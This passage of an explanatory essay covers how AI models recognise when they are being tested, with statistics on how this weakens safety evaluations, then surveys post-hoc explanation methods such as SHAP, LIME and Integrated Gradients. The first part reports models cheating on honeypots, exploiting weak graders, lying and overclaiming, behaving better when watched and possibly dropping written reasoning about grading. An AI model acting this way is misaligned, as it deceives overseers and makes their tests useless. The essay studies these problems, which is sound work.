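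The result also doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, who found no significant change when they only announced an evaluation. peralice's sentence also mentions what the benchmark measures, which is a strong hint about the objective. The models and tasks differed too.

peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of honeypots. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But on an ordinary programming benchmark task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaw. peralice's tentative conclusion is that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If that's right, someone who compared the two models only on honeypots would have thought Fable 5.2 about three times as honest.

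Older models can react to similar cues. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports that Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten of them everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. How often a model followed the rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, between prompts suggesting that someone might monitor the answers and prompts suggesting that nobody would.

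### How the UK AI Security Institute measured awareness

Testers can try to remove the signs that give a test away. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried this in a study of whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research at an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The study tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It used Petri, a testing program in which a second language model plays the user and invents the output of the tools. The standard version of Petri often produced replies that looked fake, so the researchers reverse-engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and built a close imitation of it.

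A model might become suspicious because the environment looks artificial or because the task is odd. To separate these causes, the researchers summarised real jobs that Institute staff had given Claude Code and ran them again in the imitation environment. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one from the imitation, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models could still pick out the test when it used the sabotage scenarios, so it was mainly the tasks, not the environment, that made the test recognisable.

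Souly and colleagues argue that when a task makes a model suspect it is being tested, the suspicion is harmless if the same task occurs in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. But many of the riskiest tasks probably don't occur in real use yet, so testers have nothing to compare with.

The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.5 did slightly better when the researchers asked both models directly to tell sabotage tests from real use. A developer who tracks only how often a model mentions tests could therefore see the lower rate as progress, even though Opus 4.5 was no worse at recognising them.

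Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. The researchers warn that they might still miss a model inclined to sabotage, because it might act only when highly confident that nobody would catch it, or wait for some other trigger.

### How much a clean result proves

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no verdict on the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo reported that the model's evaluation awareness was "so strong" that Apollo could not properly assess its alignment.

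Some arithmetic shows why a tester might give up. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of test cases and always behaves well in them. In the other cases it fails at the rate $p$ at which it fails in use. Its failure rate in the test is then $p(1-a)$, and if the tester sees no failures in $n$ cases, the 95% bound on the failure rate in use becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

For 3,000 clean cases, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises them all, the test gives no bound, however many cases it includes. These bounds are probably too low, because the cases that offer the best chance to misbehave are often the ones that look most like tests.

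If $a$ were only 17.1%, the rate at which the early Opus 4.5 said it recognised a test, the bound would rise only from 0.1% to 0.12%. The dispute is therefore largely about how much more often models recognise tests than say so. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe, and that this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence (reported in Business Standard, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Anthropic is making its tests more realistic but intends to keep other lines of argument alongside them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, an OpenAI study, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) consider the problem already present. They cite Redwood Research's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's own on o3 as cases in which models' awareness of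 being tested influenced the results of alignment tests.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, is somewhat more favourable to tests. It accepts that a model's awareness of being tested can make tests overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. But models that scored better on the evaluation Hsu and Arnesen studied also tended to do better in production, so OpenAI still considers that evaluation useful for comparing models. This is a reasonable defence of the evaluation, though a ranking can't show whether the best model is safe enough to release. Rankings can also be wrong if one model recognises tests more readily than another, as peralice's comparison of Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 suggests.

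Bad results are also open to dispute. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, suggest that models may misbehave in tests because safety researchers would find that interesting. Models that were told they were in real use still classified 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations. The researchers argue that a model that wanted to hide bad aims should behave well whenever it suspects a test, so there must be another explanation when a model suspects a test and misbehaves anyway. They concede that a sophisticated schemer might not act on every suspicion.

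Even if Baek and colleagues are right, the misbehaviour could still occur outside tests. Hsu and Arnesen's models mentioned an evaluation in up to 23.5% of the real cases. An agent that deletes files because it infers that a tester wants it to could also delete a customer's files if the customer's project looks like a test.

OpenAI also relies on monitoring real use, which can miss misbehaviour, and on AI agents that search for misbehaviour by changing the tasks and trying again. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, they found about as much evaluation awareness as in production. But replaying an agent's tasks requires a language model to simulate the tools' replies, and OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the simulation.

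Apollo Research is now trying to combine several kinds of evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with Apollo and three other organisations, for them to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence about training would be especially useful, because it doesn't depend on how a model behaves when tested.

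The claim about detectable reasoning may be the hardest to establish. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 stated more often in alignment tests that it was being tested, with the rate rising from 2% to 20.6% during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They also measured the broader category of reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of runs late in the abilities training to 2.7% in the released version, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about grading. The researchers are still working on a way to tell which happened.

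## What after-the-fact explanations compute

The lender's credit model cannot recognise a test, but a clean result still does not show how it will treat an applicant unlike the 3,000 in the trial. The reasons behind particular scores could help. If a missed payment pushed one applicant over the cut-off, the lender might expect the model to treat other people with missed payments in much the same way. Post-hoc explanation methods each perform a specific calculation on the model. The results seem to provide such reasons, but they do not support several conclusions that people commonly draw from them.

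### Shapley values for a model with two inputs

Suppose the lender has a much smaller model with two yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and whether they started their job in the past month. It returns these probabilities of default:

| | Established job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 10% | 10% |
| Missed payment | 20% | 60% |

The lender rejects anyone who scores above 25%. An applicant with a missed payment and a new job scores 60%, which is 50 points more than someone with neither. How much of the difference comes from the missed payment and how much from the new job?

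The answer depends on the order in which we add them. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 10 points and the new job then adds 40. If the new job comes first, it adds nothing and the missed payment then adds 50. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which is 30 points for the missed payment and 20 for the new job. The idea comes from game theory, which uses it to divide a team's winnings among its members.

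For a set of features $F$, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. In the example it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular method SHAP on this formula. They showed that among methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers account for the whole output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

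The proof takes $v$ as given, but a model normally needs all its inputs, so someone has to define what leaving one out means. The example above used a reference person with neither problem. Lundberg and Lee instead average the output over people who share the known features, then simplify the calculation by treating the features as independent. Software that does this fills the gaps from other people's records, which can create a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The network's score for this impossible person then becomes part of a real applicant's explanation. Because 2,400 features have far too many subsets to evaluate, SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

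### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay the same. For a linear score, these rates are the coefficients.

A slope can fail to show what brought the output to its current level. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its slope is zero, although moving from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. If a credit-risk score stops rising after the third missed payment, its slope with respect to missed payments is zero for an applicant with five, even if those payments are the whole reason for the rejection.

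Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image. It follows a straight line from there to the actual input $x$, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the flat example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature gets the full 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to estimate the average slope. The scores depend heavily on the baseline. An input that equals its baseline value always gets zero, so if the baseline is a person with no missed payments, a clean record can never count in anyone's favour.

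Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide the whole change in output among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of the amounts supported by an applicant's income and savings. If income supports €1,000 and savings support €3,000, the offer is €1,000. With a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients credits the whole offer to income, because income is the tighter limit at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the applicant's values. Shapley values credit €500 to each, because neither would secure any loan alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose example this adapts, concede that the choice between the two answers is "somewhat subjective".

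Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) hoped to single out their method, integrated gradients, by listing properties that any good method should have. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that only this method had those properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports this and proves that the method is unique under each of four other sets of properties. Such a proof shows which method follows from which properties, but users still have to decide whether those properties suit their question.

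### LIME's local stand-in

LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain how a model classified an email, it makes several thousand variants by deleting words at random and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variants that are closer to the original and allowing only a small number of words into the formula. The coefficients of those words are the explanation. In symbols, LIME returns

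$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g\in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $G$ is the set of simple formulas it may choose from, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a formula $g$ departs from the model $f$ on the variants, $\pi_x$ weights each variant by closeness, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated formulas.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. An explanation made of image patches cannot show that a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone is in all the patches. If the model is strongly curved even close to the case, no linear formula will be faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variants and showing users the result. The explanation can also change depending on how quickly the weights fall with distance, which someone has to choose.

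### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed a decision, to help them understand it, contest it, or get a different one next time. In their example, a lender rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation gives alternative values for some of the inputs and states the output that the model would have returned with everything else unchanged. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of statement in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

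Ideally the change should be as small as possible, but there is no natural way to compare £15,000 of income with five more years in a job. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open and suggest that several varied counterfactuals may be more useful than the closest one. They also allow combined changes, such as a new career and its salary.

For the applicant with a missed payment and a new job, the two-input model has two counterfactuals. With an established job they would score 20%, and with no missed payment 10%, so either change would get them the loan. Now compare a second model:

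| | Established job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 10% | 30% |
| Missed payment | 40% | 60% |

In this model, a missed payment always adds 30 points and a new job always adds 20, so the applicant's Shapley values are the same as before, 30 and 20. But removing only the missed payment would leave the applicant at 30%, and changing only the new job to an established one would leave them at 40%, both still above the cut-off. An applicant who receives only the Shapley values can't tell whether waiting until their job counts as established would help, which a counterfactual would show.

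A counterfactual applies only to the change it describes, so the statement about £45,000 would extend to £50,000 only if the lender could also show that more income never raises the score.

### Faithful, plausible and local

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one of its decisions listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

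This explanation was implausible but apparently faithful. Anyone who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred a false one that mentioned churches and prayer. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn that false but convincing explanations give people unsupported confidence in a model. They also point out that agreement with human intuition is poor evidence of faithfulness, since people don't know what the true explanation looks like.

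Even a faithful explanation may hold only locally. In the first two-input model, a missed payment adds 10 points for people with established jobs and 50 for people with new ones, so an explanation of one rejection does not apply to all applicants. The word "local" can also mislead because it has two meanings. LIME and gradients are local because they mainly examine inputs close to the case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are local only in that they explain one person's score, which they do by comparing that person with a baseline that may be very far away.

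### Two models with the same score and opposite slopes

A model with a single feature $x$ shows why the distance to the baseline matters. The applicant has $x=5$, and the baseline values are 0 and 10, each equally likely. Two new models, A and B, return the following outputs, with straight lines in between:

| $x$ | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.4 | 2 |
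| Model B | 2 | 4.4 | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over the baseline. With only one feature, that feature must receive the whole difference. For both models this is

$$4 - \frac{2+2}{2} = +2.$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete, so they give the feature a score of +2 for both A and B. But increasing the feature from 5 to 6 raises A's output to 4.4 and lowers B's to 3.6. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output.

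A SHAP score can also change when the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same. If we leave A unchanged between 4 and 6 but make it return 6 at both 0 and 10, its score at $x=5$ drops to −2. *VARSHAP* (2025) presents this dependence on distant behaviour as a basic weakness of SHAP and proposes a more local measure based on variance.

A feature can also score zero when the output depends on it. For example, the function $f(x)=x$ returns 5 at $x=5$ and averages 5 over the baseline, so the feature scores zero even though every increase in $x$ raises the output.

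Gradients do better here because the slope at 5, which is +0.4 for A and −0.4 for B, correctly predicts the effect of a small change. The slope can be wrong about a larger change too. Model A returns 3.2 at $x=8$, which is less than it returns at 5. The slope of a LIME-style straight line depends on the range of inputs it is fitted to. A line fitted close to 5 would have A's slope of 0.4, but one fitted evenly to the whole range from 0 to 10 has a slope of only about 0.05.

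### Why the problem is general

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that A and B are not an exceptional case. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

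The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that, whatever a model does inside the neighbourhood, some model in the class does the same there and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses, that the output rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. They see the attribution and may apply any decision rule, including one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models of the rising kind, that it correctly accepts "rises". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models of the falling kind, that it correctly chooses "falls". The theorem is that

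$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets one half for each, and one who always answers "rises" gets 1 and 0. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination than these guesses give.

The proof generalises the baseline trick. For any behaviour near the applicant and any target score, Bilodeau and colleagues build a model with both by adjusting its outputs farther away until the baseline average gives that score. A rising model and a falling model can therefore always have the same score, and a rule that uses only the score must give the same answer for both.

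They apply the theorem to a study of cancer trials. Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) had concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The conclusion may be true, but the theorem shows that it needs evidence besides the Shapley values.

### Eight datasets

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a decision rule might still work well for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and examined 20 test cases per network.

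The researchers set two tasks. The first was to determine whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, which is what a rejected applicant needs to know. The second was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, which could reveal that a model relies on a feature it shouldn't use. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each case, varied the feature across the copies by up to 10% of its range in each direction, and ran the model on all of them.

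SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the networks there had learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The researchers found no way to know in advance which method would work for a given task.

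The result is strong evidence against using SHAP to advise applicants, though it covers only small networks and two narrowly defined tasks. It doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates, because the scores may correctly divide up the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its baseline output, and still be useless for predicting how a change in income would affect the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then query the model repeatedly. For models A and B, one query at $x=5.1$ shows which way the output moves nearby. Many more queries are needed when several features may change together. In one of their examples, a user knows a limit on how steep the model is and wants to know whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries are enough to catch over 90% of sensitive models with no false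 alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach could not cover all combinations of the lender's 2,400 inputs.

### When an explanation does carry over to nearby cases

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because they are not a rich class. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Unless that difference is zero, a reader who knows it can divide the SHAP value by it to recover the coefficient, which applies to every applicant. The sign of the SHAP value alone doesn't indicate whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the risk. For example, if higher income lowers risk, income still gets a positive SHAP value for an applicant who earns less than average.

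Gradients are also exempt, because they aren't complete in this sense, and they reliably predict sufficiently small changes, but it is hard to know how small is small enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) approach this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* by asking how far an explanation narrows down the models that a user should still consider possible. They call an explanation informative if the remaining set of models is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone. They measure a set's complexity roughly by how well its models can fit random noise.

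By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. A user who learns the exact slope at one point still does not know how soon the slope changes. Explanations become informative once the user knows that the model is simple or smooth, for example that the decision tree has few levels or that the slope changes slowly.

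Suppose the slope of a risk score is −2 points per €100 of monthly income, and the lender can show that the slope changes by at most 0.5 for each further €100. Based on this slope, €200 more income should lower the score by 4 points. This prediction can be off by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5\times 2^2 = 1$ point, so the score will fall by between 3 and 5 points. Without the limit, the same slope is compatible with any effect.

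Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose such properties, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. They find it hard to imagine that current methods could satisfy the EU AI Act without additions of this kind. The difficulty for the lender is that it would have to establish the limit for its own network, and if the network is not in fact smooth, there is no useful limit to disclose. (Other researchers would rather replace such networks with models that people can read directly.)

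### When the methods disagree

Data scientists often run more than one explanation method on the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often found that the explanations conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

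The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches very similarly (correlation 0.90), while two gradient-based methods' rankings of individual pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001). The methods also disagreed more on loan applications with 20 features than on criminal records with seven, so they may disagree even more on a model with 2,400.

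Some of this conflict is only apparent. In the linear example above, the gradient for income is negative and the SHAP value is positive. Both are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of earning more, while the SHAP value compares the applicant with the average. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed with smoothed gradients, and that Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods from different groups disagreed, as we would expect if the first group measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Agreement between two similar methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

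Users rarely resolve conflicts in this way. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations, and in 86% of the responses about how they settle disagreements, people described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no idea. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, such as the choice of reference, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. A checklist would help a data scientist see why two explanations differ, but an applicant would still need to know which one answers their question.

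The model itself is another source of instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to a single model and stable. It reports that the feature SHAP ranks first changes in 68% of 77 public datasets, even though SHAP correctly computes the values for each model. If training can produce many equally accurate models, some relying on income and others on rent, a faithful explanation has to change with the model.

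### An unclear target, no error rate and no follow-up

Critics from the philosophy of science raise three broader objections. One is that people who ask for an explanation often haven't decided whether they want to understand the model or the world. An explanation of Epic's first sepsis model might list antibiotics as a reason for a high score. That may be true of the model, but antibiotics don't cause sepsis, and a doctor who stopped giving them to lower the score would harm the patient.

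The two versions of SHAP reflect this ambiguity. Suppose half of all applicants have low income and low rent, and the other half have high income and high rent. A model ignores rent and scores applicants 1 if their income is low and 0 otherwise. A low-income applicant therefore scores 0.5 above average. If the software treats income and rent as independent, income gets 0.5 and rent gets nothing, which correctly describes the model. If it accounts for the link between them, each gets 0.25. The second answer may interest an economist who wants to know what low rent indicates about an applicant, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses rent.

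The second objection is that explanations usually come without an error rate. The lender's test result has a bound of 0.1%, but a letter that attributes 12 points to missed payments gives no margin of error. LIME draws its variants at random, so a second run may pick different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Repeating the calculation shows how stable the numbers are, but even perfectly stable numbers can support a false conclusion, as with models A and B.

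The lender could get a meaningful error rate by testing explanations as predictions. For instance, it could randomly sample 300 applicants whose explanations suggest that more income would help, raise each one's income by €100, and rerun the model. If the score falls every time, the usual $3/n$ bound puts the failure rate for such applicants below 1%, with 95% confidence. This test takes little effort because it requires only the model's outputs.

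The third objection is that most methods give a single fixed explanation, while people usually come to understand something by asking further questions. A loan applicant who reads that missed payments counted against them may want to know whether it would help to repay a credit card or apply with a partner. A doctor would ask different questions about the same model. An interactive tool that lets people change the inputs would serve both better than a fixed list of numbers. But it would also make a lender's model easier to copy or game, so companies may resist offering one to the public.

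### Explanations as hypotheses

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept much of this and still find the methods useful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. On this view, an explanation is a quick way to find out what to test next. The paper also describes training models so that different explanation methods agree more, though agreement doesn't by itself make the shared answer right.

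For example, developers couldn't tell from the religion classifier's 94% accuracy that it would fail on messages without headers, and nobody had thought to test it on them. After seeing "Posting" in an explanation, a developer can delete the word from a hundred messages and count how many classifications change. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that people without machine learning expertise could use LIME to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Here the explanations did help people predict behaviour on unseen cases, because the users knew which words have to do with religion, and the test data couldn't show that.

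Madsen and colleagues are sceptical of post-hoc methods in general, but make a similar case for using them where someone can check the results. In drug discovery, an explanation may point to a region of a genome, and a laboratory experiment can then show whether the region matters. In hiring, standard fairness metrics cover only attributes that someone has thought to measure. Madsen and colleagues cite a hospital that accepted only candidates with programming experience for jobs that involved typing patient data into a computer. An explanation might reveal such a rule, and someone could then use ordinary statistics to measure how many people it had excluded.

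This defence works best for developers and auditors, who can run the follow-up test. A rejected applicant can't, and in a dispute the lender may give them whichever explanation suits its case. The defence also depends on the methods finding real problems fairly often. A false lead wastes a developer's afternoon, but if the explanations always omit the feature that matters, the developer may stop looking. To measure how often explanations miss the real cause, researchers need models in which they already know it, usually because they planted it.

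## Experiments on whether explanations report the real cause

To test whether explanations report the real cause of an output, researchers can plant a cause in a model's training data or input, confirm that it changes the output, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

### How to plant a cause

The lender could run such an experiment on a copy of its credit model. Before training the copy, it alters the records so that everyone who applied between midnight and 1 a.m. appears to have defaulted. After training, it takes applications that the copy accepts, changes only the submission time to fall within that hour, and runs them again. If the copy rejects nearly all of them, the hour is causing the rejections. Without this check, an explanation that left out the hour might be correct. The lender then runs SHAP on a few hundred applications from that hour and counts how often the hour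 appears among the main reasons.

The experiment also needs to test the explanation method on a copy of the model that ignores the hour, using the same applications. A method that always listed the hour would find every planted fault of this kind, but it would be useless because it would also list the hour for the copy.

With language models, researchers usually add a known cause to the input. They ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

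One miss refutes the claim that a method always reports the real cause. A success rate is harder to use. If SHAP lists the hour in 90% of cases, that figure applies only to strong, simple faults like this one. Faults that arise naturally in training may involve many inputs at once, and nobody has a list of them to sample at random. An explanation that mentions the planted cause may also omit causes that nobody planted.

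### Heat maps from scrambled networks

An early experiment on image classifiers instead destroyed what the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied feature attributions for images, which software usually draws as a heat map over the picture. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. A map that describes what the network learned should change completely as the weights are replaced.

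Maps made from plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while it computes the gradient, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its relation to the original almost at once.

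In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that networks could only memorise them. The networks got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise digits. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using any trained model.

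People would probably have found such a map convincing because it highlighted the bird. But the bird is also what stands out in the picture, so the map could look right without depending on the network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task can distort this check. Its experiment used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. The check therefore gave no reason to prefer one method to the other. The paper still accepts the principle that a map used for debugging must depend on the model.

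In 2020, Adebayo and other colleagues repeated the randomisation on ordinary photographs, using another ImageNet network. Guided BackProp and several related methods were again insensitive to changes in the upper layers. It seems that Guided BackProp can pick out the relevant object in some pictures without helping to reveal that part of a network is broken.

Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer image classifier, whose maps changed a great deal when its weights were randomized. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The check doesn't support that conclusion, because a method that returned meaningless numbers calculated from the weights would also pass.

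### Birds against the sky, dogs among bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a cause in the training data. They pasted every bird onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown the backgrounds alone, the network sorted them into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them.

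The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison, but the ideal map in that comparison was partly based on each method's own output for the empty background. Most of the maps showed the fault, though less clearly than the more lenient scores suggest.

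To test whether people would act on the maps, the researchers asked 54 people to take the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and the maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

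They were much firmer about models trained on wrong labels or with a scrambled top layer, and mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. That is little help with unseen cases. A model that relies on the sky may label every bird in the test correctly and fail on the first bird indoors, so the map is the only warning the tester gets. (Dog breeds are also familiar to many people. Adebayo and colleagues were unsure whether participants would rely on predictions as much in a field they knew nothing about.)

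The maps also did little to show when an input was unfamiliar. Given pictures of clothing, a network trained on handwritten digits produced maps that looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing, even though the two networks ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders. In another user study that Adebayo and colleagues cite, heat maps helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

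### A cue that nobody suspects

The researchers in these experiments knew what they were looking for, but a hospital that buys a model for reading X-rays usually doesn't. One real model for detecting hip fractures turned out to rely on which scanner had taken the X-ray.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore asked whether explanations can reveal a cue that the user does not already suspect, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted three kinds of cue in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then moved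 more than 85% of these pictures to the class that went with the cue, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

When a picture contained the tag, the faulty models' maps highlighted it fairly well, but normal models' maps often did too. On the dog pictures, the similarity score between plain gradient maps and a map of the tag alone was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. The tag is conspicuous, so a user who saw it highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model used it. All the attribution methods did poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

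The explanations could not highlight the tag in pictures that had none. Adebayo and colleagues advise running the explanation on inputs that contain the suspected visible cue, but this is only possible once someone suspects it. The lender has the same problem with model B, which rejects newcomers who already have a mortgage. The explanations for thousands of ordinary applicants could all be correct without revealing that exception.

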